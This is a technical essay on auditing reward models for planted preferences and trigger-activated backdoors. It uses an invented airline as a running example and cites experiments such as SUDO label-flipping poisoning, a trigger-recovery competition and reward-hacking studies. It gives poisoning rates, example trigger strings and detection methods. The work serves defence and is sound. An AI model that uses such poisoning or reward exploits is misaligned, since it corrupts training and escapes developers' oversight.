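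These results apply only in part to planted preferences, because the search is designed to find bad answers. A good answer about cheap flights can include praise for an airline, and a large λ would steer the search away from that answer if the reference scored the rest of it highly. These models also had no planted preferences. In the synthetic test, the candidate and the reference learned from the same comparisons, so any planted preference would have been in both. The 99% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well the search finds planted preferences.

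### Choosing λ and the threshold

A simple calculation shows why an auditor needs a smaller λ. Suppose the planted content raises the candidate's score by b and lowers the reference's by c, and the two models' scores for ordinary answers to a prompt have a correlation of ρ. Measured in standard deviations of the gap, the content's advantage is

$$\frac{b + \lambda c}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda^2 - 2\lambda\rho}}$$

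The table gives this advantage for a bonus of one standard deviation (b = 1) and a reference that neither rewards nor penalizes the content (c = 0). Ranking by the candidate's score alone would give an advantage of 1.

| Correlation ρ | λ = ρ | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 2.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.8 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 0.10 |

If the planted bonus doesn't affect the reference model's score, the best λ equals the correlation between the two models' scores. At λ = 10, the search mostly minimizes the reference model's score, and the planted bonus almost disappears. A poorly correlated reference adds nearly as much noise as it removes, and at λ = 1 it can be worse than using no reference.

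A well-matched reference can make rare content easier to find. At ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.8, a bonus of one standard deviation counts as 1.67 standard deviations. For a name with a base rate of 0.1%, the share of best-of-32 winners that contain it rises from 0.55% to about 1.2%, or from 11 to 23 winners in an audit of 2,000 prompts. The share still can't exceed 3.2%, because the comparison can only select from answers the policy wrote.

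The gain is larger in reinforcement learning. By the rough formula for a run that stops at 5 nats, a one-standard-deviation bonus multiplies the odds of a name by about 24 when the reward is the candidate's score, and by about 190 when the reward is the gap. A base rate of 0.01% would rise to 0.24% in the first case and 1.9% in the second. The formula assumes that the policy moves efficiently toward the optimum, which doesn't happen in real runs.

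If the reference model penalizes the content, a somewhat larger λ helps. The auditor won't know this beforehand, but can re-rank stored answers at several values of λ with almost no compute and look for content that appears in more than one list. A reinforcement-learning run needs a fixed λ from the start, so it makes sense to re-rank first.

The threshold involves a similar choice. A threshold at the candidate's average score for a prompt would keep 84% of answers with a one-standard-deviation bonus. Raising it by two standard deviations would keep only 16% of them and drop the rest because their other content was unremarkable. A low threshold lets through more answers that the candidate only mildly likes, but the gap already ranks those.

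### A keyword test with several reference models

The keyword experiment in *Alignment Tampering* provides data on how much the choice of reference matters. The researchers built a policy whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", then had GPT-4.1 rank its answers by helpfulness and harmlessness to produce the training comparisons. In 41.2% of these comparisons, only the preferred answer contained the word, and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. People recruited online made similar choices (36.1% and 1.3%). The labellers judged honestly, but the reward model still learned to favour the keyword, which won 76.9% of the paired comparisons described earlier.

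Seven other reward models scored the same pairs. Three of them (InfoRM, WARM and RRM) were trained on the same comparisons as the candidate, using methods meant to resist reward hacking. The other four came from outside the experiment.

The table gives the gap at λ = 1, which is the candidate's preference for the keyword minus the other model's, with each preference first divided by the standard deviation of that model's scores. In the matched pairs, the candidate's own preference was 0.36 standard deviations. The last column gives the same difference for answers that the tampered policy wrote.

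| Reference | Trained on the same comparisons | Preferred the keyword in matched pairs | Gap, matched pairs | Gap, policy's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARM | Yes | 96.8% | −0.30 | −0.07 |
| InfoRM | Yes | 87.0% | −0.14 | −0.16 |
| RRM | Yes | 62.6% | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| QRM | No | 30.3% | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Skywork | No | 24.2% | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| URM | No | 12.9% | 1.01 | 0.23 |

The fourth outside model, SARM, scored the keyword version higher in 13.8% of pairs, but its published scores are rounded too coarsely for the subtraction. The standard deviations include differences between prompts, so all the gaps are approximate.

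In the matched pairs, the outside models penalized the keyword, so the gap was more than twice the candidate's preference for it. WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models, rewarded the keyword even more than the candidate did. Using WARM as the reference would steer the search away from the word the auditor needs to find.

The last column shows that an outside reference can fail too. For two of the three outside models in the table, most of the gap disappeared because the tampered policy's better answers were the ones with the keyword. This is another reason to draw some answers from an unrelated model. The researchers also trained two unrelated policies against the tampered reward model. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other, so the reward model's preference could spread without the tampered policy.

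### When the reference has the same flaw

Even a small overlap in training data may give the reference model the same flaw. A further test in *Alignment Tampering* mixed comparisons that favoured the keyword into an ordinary preference dataset. When these comparisons made up 3% of the data, best-of-n sampling did not noticeably amplify the keyword, but at 5% it amplified the keyword to a degree comparable with the original tampered dataset. Two developers who use the same public collections, or buy comparisons from the same supplier, could easily share that much data.

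A developer who knows which supplier each comparison came from can train a reference model without one supplier's data, keeping everything else the same. The two models share a base language model and a training recipe, so preferences inherited from the base model should largely cancel. If a name has a large gap, the omitted data is the likely source. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model took Bukharin and colleagues about four hours on eight GPUs, so repeating this for a handful of suppliers is feasible. This method would miss a preference that came from several suppliers.

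Another approach does not use a second reward model. *Adversarial Reward Auditing* compared its Auditor, which reads the candidate's internal representations, with Adv-RM. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave in to users' mistaken objections in 36.4% of cases after training with the Auditor's filter and 47.6% after training with Adv-RM. The researchers attribute the difference to Adv-RM's two reward models having learned the same biases from the same data. Another test used 500 good answers and 500 exploits with similarly high scores, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. On average, the Auditor estimated the probability that an answer was genuine at 0.89 for the good answers and 0.21 for the exploits.

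The Auditor would probably do much worse on a planted preference. It learns what a genuine answer looks like from the preferred answers in the training comparisons, which is where an attacker would plant the preference. The researchers check those answers against measures of task performance, but an accurate answer that also praises Norvane could pass. They acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

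### Innocent disagreement

Independent reward models often disagree, as Christian and colleagues' ten did, and tampering is almost never the reason. In the synthetic Adv-RM test, the gap between the two models' scores had almost no correlation with quality for the starting policy's answers (−0.05). After optimization, when the gaps were much larger, the correlation was −0.70. A gap of ordinary size is therefore weak evidence of either tampering or low quality.

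Subtracting the reference's score also adds the reference's biases to the gap, with the sign reversed. Among the models that Fein and colleagues tested, the correlation between score and answer length on a standard benchmark was 0.61 for the oldest model and 0.27 for one of the newest. With the oldest as the reference, the gap would favour short answers even if the candidate had no preference for brevity. A reference that often sides with mistaken users would fill the list of winners with answers that contradict the user. The auditor should check the reference's own biases before reading the winners, to recognize where those biases appear in reverse.

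Using several references reduces this noise. Suppose each model's score is the sum of a shared part and an independent part, with a correlation of 0.8 between any two models. At λ = 1, a bonus of one standard deviation in the candidate's score equals 1.58 standard deviations of the score difference with one reference, and 1.94 with the average of three. More references can't raise this above 2.24, because the candidate's own harmless peculiarities remain. A bonus for missing punctuation, like the one Adv-RM found in Nemotron 340B, would show up as clearly as a planted bonus for an airline, however many references the auditor used.

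## Finding the pattern in the top-scoring outputs

An audit with 2,000 prompts produces 2,000 top-scoring outputs, each answering a different question. At 300 words each, they would take about 40 hours to read, and a reader could easily overlook 24 mentions of Norvane, the invented airline. Software can count such mentions much more reliably, but the auditor has to choose what to compare the counts with and allow for chance.

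### Losing answers as the control group

The losing answers to the same prompts are a better control group for the winners than a general collection of text. Comparing the winners with general text would mostly reveal what the prompts were about, since answers about bread contain the word "flour". Each prompt contributes one winner and, with 32 draws, 31 losers, so every subject makes up the same share of both groups.

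If a phrase has nothing to do with the score, each answer that contains it has a 1 in 32 chance of being the winner, so a phrase that appears in 128 of the 64,000 answers should appear in about four winners. A short reinforcement-learning run produces no losing draws, so the auditor uses the starting policy's answers to the same prompts for comparison.

The control group removes differences in subject but not in style. If the candidate scores long answers higher, the winners will be longer, so any given phrase is more likely to appear in them. The auditor can reduce this effect by comparing each winner only with the few losers closest to it in length, but this makes the control group smaller.

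### What to count

The simplest unit to count is a word or short phrase, up to about three words. It is better to count the answers that contain a phrase than its total occurrences, because one answer that repeats "Norvane" thirty times shouldn't weigh as much as thirty answers that mention it once. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) counts documents for much the same reason, to measure how widely people use a word.

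Names are worth listing separately. A program that recognizes named entities can collect every company, person, place and product, and merge "Norvane", "Norvane Airlines" and "Norvane's" into one entry.

Text cleaning that is normal elsewhere can remove the patterns an auditor is looking for. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) removed punctuation, digits and formatting before comparing explanations written by clinicians and by language models. That suited its purpose, but the same step would have hidden the triple spaces that Skywork-V2-8B favoured. An auditor should keep emoji, spacing and bold text, and can also count structural features such as bullet points. *UNMASK* writes each pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text, so "contains exactly four bullet points" can go into the same table as "contains Norvane".

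### A score that handles rare words

Ranking phrases by how many times more common they are in the top-scoring outputs puts chance occurrences first, because a misspelling that appears once there and nowhere else is infinitely more common. Ranking by the difference in counts favours everyday words instead. *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) presents a compromise, developed to find the words that distinguish one political side's language from the other's. The method adds imaginary observations to both groups before comparing them, then divides the result by its uncertainty.

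Let y be the number of winners that contain a phrase, out of n winners, and y′ the number of control answers that contain it, out of n′. The auditor adds α₀ imaginary answers to each group, of which α contain the phrase. Setting α/α₀ to the phrase's overall rate means that the additions pull both groups toward no difference. The log-odds ratio and its z-score are

$$\delta = \log\frac{y+\alpha}{n+\alpha_0-y-\alpha} - \log\frac{y'+\alpha}{n'+\alpha_0-y'-\alpha}, \qquad z = \frac{\delta}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{y+\alpha}+\dfrac{1}{y'+\alpha}}}$$

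The table applies this to four invented cases, with 2,000 winners, 62,000 losers and α₀ = 1,000.

| Content | Winners with it | Losers with it | Times more common in winners | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off misspelling | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0.9 |
| Common phrase | 250 | 6,150 | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Less common phrase | 12 | 116 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Planted name | 24 | 104 | 7.2 | 7.5 |

The misspelling drops to the bottom of the ranking, and the planted name scores well above the rest. *Gendered Conversation in a Social Game-Streaming Platform* (2016), which used the method to compare the language around male and female streamers, says it often does better than other common measures because it doesn't overemphasize chance variation in rare words. The method also works with groups of very different sizes, which an audit always has.

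### Luck among 50,000 phrases

The third row of the table looks suspicious, since the phrase is three times as common among the winners as among the losers. In an audit that tests many phrases, though, results like this are routine. Suppose the auditor tests 50,000 phrases and each should appear in four winners by chance. Counts of rare, independent events roughly follow the Poisson distribution, which gives these probabilities:

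| Winners with the phrase | Probability by chance | Phrases expected to reach it by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 12 or more | 0.0009 | 46 |
| 15 or more | 1 in 50,000 | 1 |
| 18 or more | 1 in 4 million | 0.01 |
| 24 or more | 1 in 100 billion | 0.0000005 |

About 46 harmless phrases would appear in 12 or more winning outputs by chance, so a count of 12 is not suspicious, but a count of 24 is. The z-score is useful for ranking phrases, but the Poisson probabilities are safer for judging whether a count is due to chance. The normal distribution would understate the probability of the planted name's result by a factor of a few hundred.

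The strictest common cut-off is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of tests. With a 5% risk and 50,000 tests, each phrase's probability under chance must be below one in a million, which requires 18 winners. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which *UNMASK* uses, limits the expected share of false leads on the list. The auditor sorts the phrases from least to most probable under chance and keeps the longest list whose last entry, in position k, has a probability below k × 0.05/50,000. For a list of 20, the last phrase would need a probability below 1 in 50,000, or 15 winners. The looser rule suits an audit because a false lead takes only a quick follow-up test to rule out, while a planted name that fails the cut-off goes into training.

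Testing fewer phrases also makes a real pattern easier to detect. Suppose the policy mentions Norvane in 0.1% of its answers and the candidate gives the name a bonus of one standard deviation. About 11 winners will contain the name, compared with two by chance. A Bonferroni correction for 50,000 phrases would require at least 13, so the name would usually fail. If the name were tested on a separate list of 2,000 names, the cut-off would be 11, and it would pass about half the time.

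Very rare names still can't be detected. At a base rate of 0.01%, only about six of the 64,000 answers mention Norvane. A bonus of two standard deviations might make three of them winners. That would be notable if Norvane were the only phrase tested, but among 50,000 equally rare phrases, dozens would do as well by chance.

These probabilities assume that the control group is fair. If the winners are 20% longer than the losers, the expected count rises from 4 to about 4.8, and the number of harmless phrases that reach 12 winners rises from 46 to about 200. Phrases also overlap, so "fly with Norvane" and "with Norvane" are hardly separate tests. To allow for overlap, the auditor can pick one of the 32 answers to each prompt at random, call it the winner, repeat the whole count and note the highest z-score. Doing this a few hundred times shows how high the top z-score gets by chance. This doesn't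 correct for length, since randomly chosen answers aren't unusually long.

As a further safeguard, the auditor can look for suspected patterns in one half of the prompts and test only those in the other half, which leaves a few dozen tests to correct for multiple comparisons. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does something similar. It ranks words by the lower of their z-scores on two benchmarks, so a word has to stand out on both. An auditor could do the same with two sampling models or two sets of prompts, although this would rank a preference lower if it applies to only one kind of prompt.

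### Content with no fixed wording

Counting phrases can't find a preference that is worded differently each time. The winners might all encourage readers to distrust their doctors, for example, without sharing any unusual phrase. The auditor can look for such a preference by grouping sentences by meaning. An embedding model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, and a clustering algorithm groups the sentences with similar lists. The auditor then counts how many winners and how many losers contain a sentence from each group, just as for a phrase.

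The auditor should sort all the answers into groups before checking which ones scored highest. Groups based only on the top-scoring answers would reflect their accidental features, which would then look like a pattern.

Grouping can also combine weak signals. Suppose six different words for creatures each appear in 8 winners where chance would produce 4. Each result has a probability of about 1 in 20, which is unremarkable among 50,000 phrases. Together the words appear 48 times where chance would produce 24, which has a probability of about 1 in 100,000.

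Published methods group patterns in different ways. *RewardExplainer* took explanations of a reward model's choices on 100 pairs of answers and clustered them by embedding. Language models then named and merged the clusters, leaving 15 general preferences. Wang and colleagues, whose search found the triple-space preference, found that a language model grouped their roughly 250 candidate descriptions more accurately than embeddings did. *UNMASK* merges two patterns only if their descriptions are similar and they match largely the same texts. An auditor would want the second condition because "recommends an airline" and "recommends a hotel" read alike but occur in different answers.

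To summarize the reward model's broad preferences, *RewardExplainer* used a language model to remove patterns that were specific to one subject or too narrow to generalize. This step would be dangerous in an audit for planted preferences, because it removes patterns such as a preference for one airline.

### The goblins

OpenAI's account of an accidental preference, published on 29 April 2026, shows how long a narrow habit can go unexplained. After GPT-5.1 launched the previous November, users complained that the chatbot was too familiar with them, and OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. "Goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, but nobody found this especially alarming.

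The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation looked at where the mentions came from. One of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose, called "Nerdy", told the model to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. If the mentions had come from an internet trend, they would have been spread more evenly across personalities.

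OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare training answers with and without the creature words. The Nerdy reward gave higher scores to answers with the words in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI had applied that reward only under the Nerdy instructions, and it attributes the habit's spread to other prompts partly to reusing model-written answers as training data. A search of GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as unexpected mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

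OpenAI retired the personality in March, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. By the time it found the cause, it had already begun training GPT-5.5, which had the habit too. OpenAI had to add an instruction to the prompt for the model's Codex version.

A check before training could plausibly have found this, because the comparison that exposed the reward needed only answers, scores and a list of words to look for, and counting phrases among the winners would have supplied the list. But the auditor would have had to run the check under the Nerdy instructions. Suppose the policy mentioned goblins in 1% of its answers under those instructions and the reward gave those answers a bonus of one standard deviation. If all 2,000 prompts carried the instructions, about 106 winners would mention goblins, compared with 20 expected by chance. If the auditor had instead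 chosen prompts in proportion to actual use, only 50 would carry the instructions. About three winners would then mention goblins, compared with 0.5 expected by chance, and hundreds of harmless phrases would be just as overrepresented. OpenAI doesn't give the actual base rate or bonus, so the real margin could have been larger or smaller. A developer with several rewards should audit each one under the conditions in which it will apply.

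No such check could have predicted how far the habit would spread through reused training data. It is also uncertain whether anyone would have acted on a list with "goblin" at the top, given that a 175% increase in live use had caused so little concern.

### Language models that propose explanations

Counting finds patterns that someone has thought to define. A language model can suggest others from the answers and their scores, and Wang and colleagues used one this way in their search. They didn't tell the language model that the scores came from a reward model, in case it just listed well-known biases such as length.

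They also tested when this first step works. They added an artificial bonus to a reward model for one of three features: opening with a word like "Sure", using section headings, or using lists. The language model could identify the rewarded feature even when random noise in the scores was large compared with the bonus, but it did much worse when few or nearly all of the answers had the feature. Each setting had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the result makes sense and suggests that this step would struggle to find a rare name in ordinary answers. Showing the language model winners beside losers should help, because optimization has already made the rewarded content more common.

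The proposals need the same caution as phrase counts. Wang and colleagues tested their surviving candidates on new prompts with a Bonferroni correction, which left 17 biases from 7 of their 20 topics. On another set of unseen prompts, with a stricter test, only 10 of the 17 were significant for both the reward model and the judge model that stood in for human preference.

*RewardExplainer* trains a language model to explain a particular reward model. Given two answers to a prompt, the trained model proposes short descriptions of what earned one of them the higher score, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". Another language model tests each description by adding the behaviour to the low-scoring answer and removing it from the high-scoring one. A description succeeds if the first edit raises the score and the second lowers it.

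In one example the prompt asked why cattle can fly. Adding "No—cattle cannot fly" to the start of the weaker answer raised its score from 0.3 to 3.0, and removing the direct denial from the stronger one lowered its score from 7.1 to 5.8.

The researchers first trained the explainer to imitate 4,825 sets of explanations by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They then had it propose several explanations for each of 4,000 further pairs and trained it to prefer those that succeeded in both directions. The table gives the share of explanations that succeeded in both directions on 300 new pairs. Contrastive Explanations is an earlier method that edits answers along a fixed list of qualities.

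| Reward model | Contrastive Explanations | GPT-4o | RewardExplainer (4 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX | 21% | 36% | 48% |
| Skywork V2 (1.7 billion) | 23% | 35% | 41% |
| RM-Mistral | 19% | 38% | 43% |

If the edits moved scores up or down at random, about a quarter of explanations would pass both tests by luck. The trained explainer did clearly better than that, but more than half of its explanations still failed at least one test, so an auditor should treat them as leads.

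The audit found that RM-Mistral was biased toward six features: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details back, broadening the scope, sounding decisive, and attaching precise-looking uncertainty estimates. Retraining the model on counterexamples to these biases raised its score on a test of resistance to reward hacking from 70.2 to 78.7. Retraining on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so most of the gain came from having more data.

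One of *RewardExplainer*'s filters is wrong for planted preferences. It counts a behaviour as a possible bias only when the reward model's choice disagrees with the human label. If the labels come from the poisoned comparisons, the reward model and the label will agree that the Norvane answer is better, and the method will discard the clue. The auditor would have to get labels from another source or drop this condition.

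A language model can also report patterns that aren't there. *Distill to Detect* (2026) used one to interview models that its researchers had secretly trained to favour owls or Fanta. In about a quarter of the sessions, the interviewer reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted, and in about 60% of those sessions it reported nothing else. The researchers therefore count how many independent sessions name the same preference and give no weight to a single report. But the nuclear finding recurred too, so recurrence alone doesn't show that a pattern is real. An auditor can also run the same language model on answers whose scores have been shuffled. Any pattern it reports as often there as on the real scores comes from the language model rather than the scores.

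### Confirming a suspect

Content can be common in high-scoring outputs without earning any reward itself, as the keyword experiment in *Alignment Tampering* showed. *UNMASK* measured how often this happens with classifiers. It found ten surface features that predicted the labels in a dataset of sentence pairs, then edited out each one to see whether two models trained on that data used it. BERT relied on nine of the ten, and RoBERTa on only six. The last step is therefore to add the suspected content to ordinary answers, or remove it from top-scoring ones, and measure how the score changes when everything else stays the same. To test a name, it is enough to replace "Norvane" with another airline. If the difference in score between the two versions has a standard deviation of one point across pairs, 100 pairs are enough to measure the average bonus to within about 0.2 points. Dividing that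 bonus by the β planned for the main run gives a rough idea of how strongly training would amplify the name.

Content with no fixed wording has to be edited by a language model, which tends to change other things as well. *RewardExplainer* limits this by first identifying the exact phrases to change. A judge model rated its removals 9.3 out of 10 for leaving the rest alone, compared with 8.0 when the editor had only the description. Wang and colleagues used editing models from three companies so that the way one model edits couldn't explain the result. *RATE* (2024) corrects for the editor by rewriting each answer twice, first to change the content and then to change it back. The auditor compares the two rewritten versions, so any general effect of the rewriting should largely cancel.

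## Rewards that depend on a trigger in the prompt

An attacker can make a planted preference depend on the prompt, so that the reward model behaves normally until the prompt contains a particular string or raises a particular topic. Suppose the candidate gives its bonus for Norvane, the invented airline, only when the user's message contains the made-up word "zembrik". Its score is then

$$r(x,y) = r_0(x,y) + b\,T(x)\,C(y)$$

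where r₀ is the score that an untampered reward model would give, T(x) is 1 if prompt x contains the trigger and 0 otherwise, and C(y) is 1 if answer y mentions Norvane. On any prompt without "zembrik", T is 0 and the candidate gives exactly the scores of an untampered model. The searches described so far hold the prompt fixed and look for better answers. On ordinary prompts they would therefore find nothing, however large the budget.

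A topic trigger is slightly easier to find than a nonsense word, because some ordinary prompts will raise the topic. If 1% do, an audit of 2,000 prompts includes 20 of them. If 0.1% of sampled answers mention Norvane and the bonus is two standard deviations, about 1.5% of the best-of-32 winners on those 20 prompts would mention it, or 0.3 winners on average. The auditor therefore has to search over prompts as well as answers.

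### A word that reverses the reward

Rando and Tramèr planted such a trigger in 2023. They started from about 42,500 public comparisons in which people had marked the less harmful of two answers. In some of these, they added the word "SUDO" to the end of the prompt and swapped the labels, so that the more harmful answer was marked as preferred. They then tested the resulting reward models on held-out pairs, with and without the word. The table gives the results for 7-billion-parameter reward models and shows whether the word also affected a chatbot trained against them.

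| Comparisons altered | Accuracy, ordinary prompts | Accuracy, word added | Chatbot affected after one pass of PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% | – |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, more strongly |

Altering 0.5% of the data, or 212 comparisons, was enough to make the reward model prefer the more harmful answer more than half the time when the trigger word was present. With 10% altered, its accuracy with the word was about 100% minus its accuracy without it. Six other strings, some only one token long, worked about as well, so an auditor can't assume that a trigger has any particular form.

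The effect was much weaker after reinforcement learning. Rando and Tramèr used a clean reward model to judge the chatbots' answers to 224 test prompts with and without the word. The word had a clear effect only when they altered at least 5% of the comparisons. The reward models at 4% and 5% behaved almost identically with the word, but only the one at 5% changed the chatbot. One reason they give is that altering more comparisons also puts more prompts with the word into the reinforcement learning, so the chatbot has more chances to earn a reward for harmful answers.

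At a 3% poisoning rate, the effect appeared with two passes of PPO instead of one. It also appeared if all the altered comparisons concerned one subject, murder, although the trigger word then had a limited effect on other harmful subjects. A short training run is therefore a poor test for a trigger, even if the auditor's prompts include the trigger word. A run of one pass could show no fault, and a main run of two passes could still pick up the behaviour. Scoring answers directly with the reward model would show the fault at a tenth of the poisoning rate.

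### Prompts that the attacker has already written

Rando and Tramèr's result depends on an assumption they call crucial, that the prompts from the comparisons are reused for reinforcement learning. If the developers had taken the reinforcement learning prompts from somewhere else, none would have contained "SUDO", and the policy would never have received any reward for responding to it. A nonsense string is therefore dangerous mainly when the attacker's prompts are used in reinforcement learning. Developers can reduce the risk by using a separate source of prompts. If they do reuse the comparison prompts, they should audit with them, because those prompts contain the trigger.

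A random sample of 2,000 such prompts would include about 100 with the trigger word at a 5% poisoning rate, but only 10 at 0.5%. Scoring every pair of answers already in the data is better, and it requires no new text. At 1,000 scores a second, 42,500 pairs take less than two minutes. The auditor then picks out the pairs where the candidate and a trusted reference reward model prefer different answers, and counts how often each word appears in their prompts. Suppose 212 prompts end in "SUDO", the reference always scores the safer answer higher, and the candidate is as accurate as it was on the test pairs. About 122 of the 212 would be picked out, compared with about 54 for an equally common harmless word.

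The auditor can also add each suspicious phrase to ordinary prompts and check whether the candidate's rankings change. The reward model with 0.5% of its data altered would rank about 37 of 50 test pairs correctly without "SUDO" and about 21 with it. The clean reward model's accuracy hardly changed when Rando and Tramèr added the word. This test takes 100 scores per phrase, so an auditor could try 50,000 phrases from the prompts in about an hour and a half.

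*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) applies the same kind of test to questions of fact. In one example, a reward model correctly ranked California above Georgia when asked which state produces the most peaches, then reversed its ranking when "SUDO" followed the question. The researchers also trained a classifier to detect such reversals from the reward model's internal features. The classifier learned from examples of reversed preferences, so an auditor would need to find a trigger before training one.

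Adding a trigger to the prompts changes the rankings of ordinary test pairs only if the planted preference concerns something that the two answers differ in, such as harmfulness. Hardly any ordinary pair has Norvane in only one answer, so adding "zembrik" would change almost none of the rankings. To find such a trigger, the auditor can rescore the 64,000 stored answers from a best-of-32 audit with each phrase added to the prompts. With a base rate of 0.1% and a bonus of two standard deviations, adding "zembrik" would raise the number of winners that mention Norvane from about two to about 31, as in the earlier example. Only the phrase can have caused this increase, because the answers are the same each time. Each phrase takes about a minute to test, and 1,000 phrases take about 18 hours.

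### The 2024 trigger-finding competition

A company that downloads a finished reward model usually doesn't have the comparisons used to train it, so it has no list of phrases to try. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2024 competition that tested how well people can find a trigger from a model alone. The organizers trained five chatbots of 7 billion parameters, each with a different planted string, and altered 25% of the comparisons to make the triggers strong. For each chatbot, entrants had to find a string of 5 to 15 tokens that made its answers as harmful as possible when added to any question. A reward model trained on clean data scored the answers, with lower scores meaning more harm.

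The competition received 12 valid entries. The table gives the average score of each chatbot's answers with no added string, with the planted string, and with the strings from the two best entries.

| Chatbot | No string | Planted string | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | −12.0 | −7.0 | −5.8 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −7.1 | −7.0 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.9 | −5.9 | −5.6 | −4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | −5.2 | −7.1 | −5.2 |
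| 5 | 1.8 | −7.5 | −6.7 | −7.3 |

Krystof Mitka, who finished second, recovered the fourth chatbot's string exactly ("ILoveAppleJuice") and the fifth's except for its final exclamation mark ("GlobalWarmingIsReal!"). The winning team's string for the fourth chatbot worked better than the planted one and shared no tokens with it. So an auditor who finds a string that changes a model's behaviour can't conclude that anyone planted it.

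Both of these entries relied on comparing the five chatbots with each other. A trigger's tokens appear unusually often in the altered data, so training should move their embeddings further than those of other tokens. The winning team listed the 1,000 tokens whose embeddings differed most between a given chatbot and each of the other four, then kept the tokens that appeared on all four lists. This reduced a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens to between 33 and 62 candidates for four of the chatbots and 480 for the other, which made random search over five-token strings feasible. For the fifth chatbot, Mitka found that "W", "arm", "Is" and "Real" stood out. Because the organizers had announced that some triggers were readable English, "Global" and "ing" were reasonable guesses for the remaining tokens.

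Rando and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor will rarely have several sister models trained on data with different triggers. A developer could come close by training a separate reward model for each supplier that leaves out that supplier's comparisons, as in the source comparison described earlier. The differences between embeddings would probably be much smaller if the attacker had altered 0.5% of the data instead of 25%. The organizers left lower poisoning rates to future work.

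### Searching the reward model itself

The competition is only indirect evidence about auditing a reward model, because the entrants were searching trained chatbots. To test a string, they had to generate answers with the chatbot and score them with the clean reward model. Gradients can't pass through written text, so the third-placed team instead looked for strings that made a set of harmful answers from another poisoned chatbot more probable.

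An auditor who has the reward model's weights doesn't need a chatbot and can follow the gradient through both the prompt and the answer, so each step of the search takes much less compute. But the entrants knew that each chatbot had a trigger at the end of the prompt that led to harmful answers, and they knew roughly how long the trigger was. An auditor knows none of this and has to find the trigger and the rewarded content at the same time.

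A joint search needs a measure that rises only when a string in the prompt changes which answers the reward model prefers. Let t be the added string, y the answer under test and y₀ an ordinary answer to the same prompt. A suitable measure is

$$\Delta(t,y) = \big[r(x \oplus t,\,y) - r(x \oplus t,\,y_0)\big] - \big[r(x,y) - r(x,y_0)\big]$$

where x ⊕ t is the prompt with the string added. The first bracket is the answer's lead with the string present, and the second is its lead without it. Subtracting the score of y₀ removes any effect that the string has on every answer alike, which wouldn't change the best policy for that prompt. For the formula at the start of this section, Δ equals b when t contains "zembrik" and only y mentions Norvane. It is zero if either is missing.

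The main difficulty is that finding only the trigger or only the name gives no reward. Greedy coordinate gradient already struggles with a name split into two tokens, where finding one token also gives no reward. Trying every combination from a list of 10,000 possible triggers and a list of 10,000 possible names would take about 28 hours at 1,000 scores a second with one prompt per combination, and nearly four months with 100 prompts per combination.

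Searching for a trigger is much easier if the auditor has a guess about what the preference concerns. Llama 2, the language model behind the competition's chatbots, has about 32,000 tokens. Testing each one on 50 pairs of safe and harmful answers would take a little under an hour. Testing every two-token string the same way would take about three years.

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, tried scans of this kind on chatbots. They trained about 800 chatbots with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a trigger switches on, and assumed that the defender knew which behaviour to worry about. They added about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, to about 150 prompts and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Including the trigger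 made the task easier than a real audit, where a list of single tokens would not contain a trigger of several tokens.

Three gradient-based searches never recovered the planted trigger. They found strings that overcame the chatbots' safety training in general, much as the competition's winning team had for the fourth chatbot. On one model, 97% of random tokens changed the answer to the one the attacker wanted, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. A joint search on a reward model could also return a string that exploits an ordinary weakness. If the auditor has the comparisons, they can help distinguish such a string from a planted trigger, which should appear in many of their prompts, whereas a string that works by accident will probably appear in none.

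Triggers of several tokens may be easier to find than the number of possible combinations suggests, because part of a trigger often works. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random subsets of a five-token trigger on three families of chatbots. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token set off the behaviour about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three or more tokens, and a third model was less responsive. If a reward model also gives part of the bonus for part of the trigger, a step-by-step search can use the rising reward to move towards the full trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to stop inexact versions of the trigger from working.

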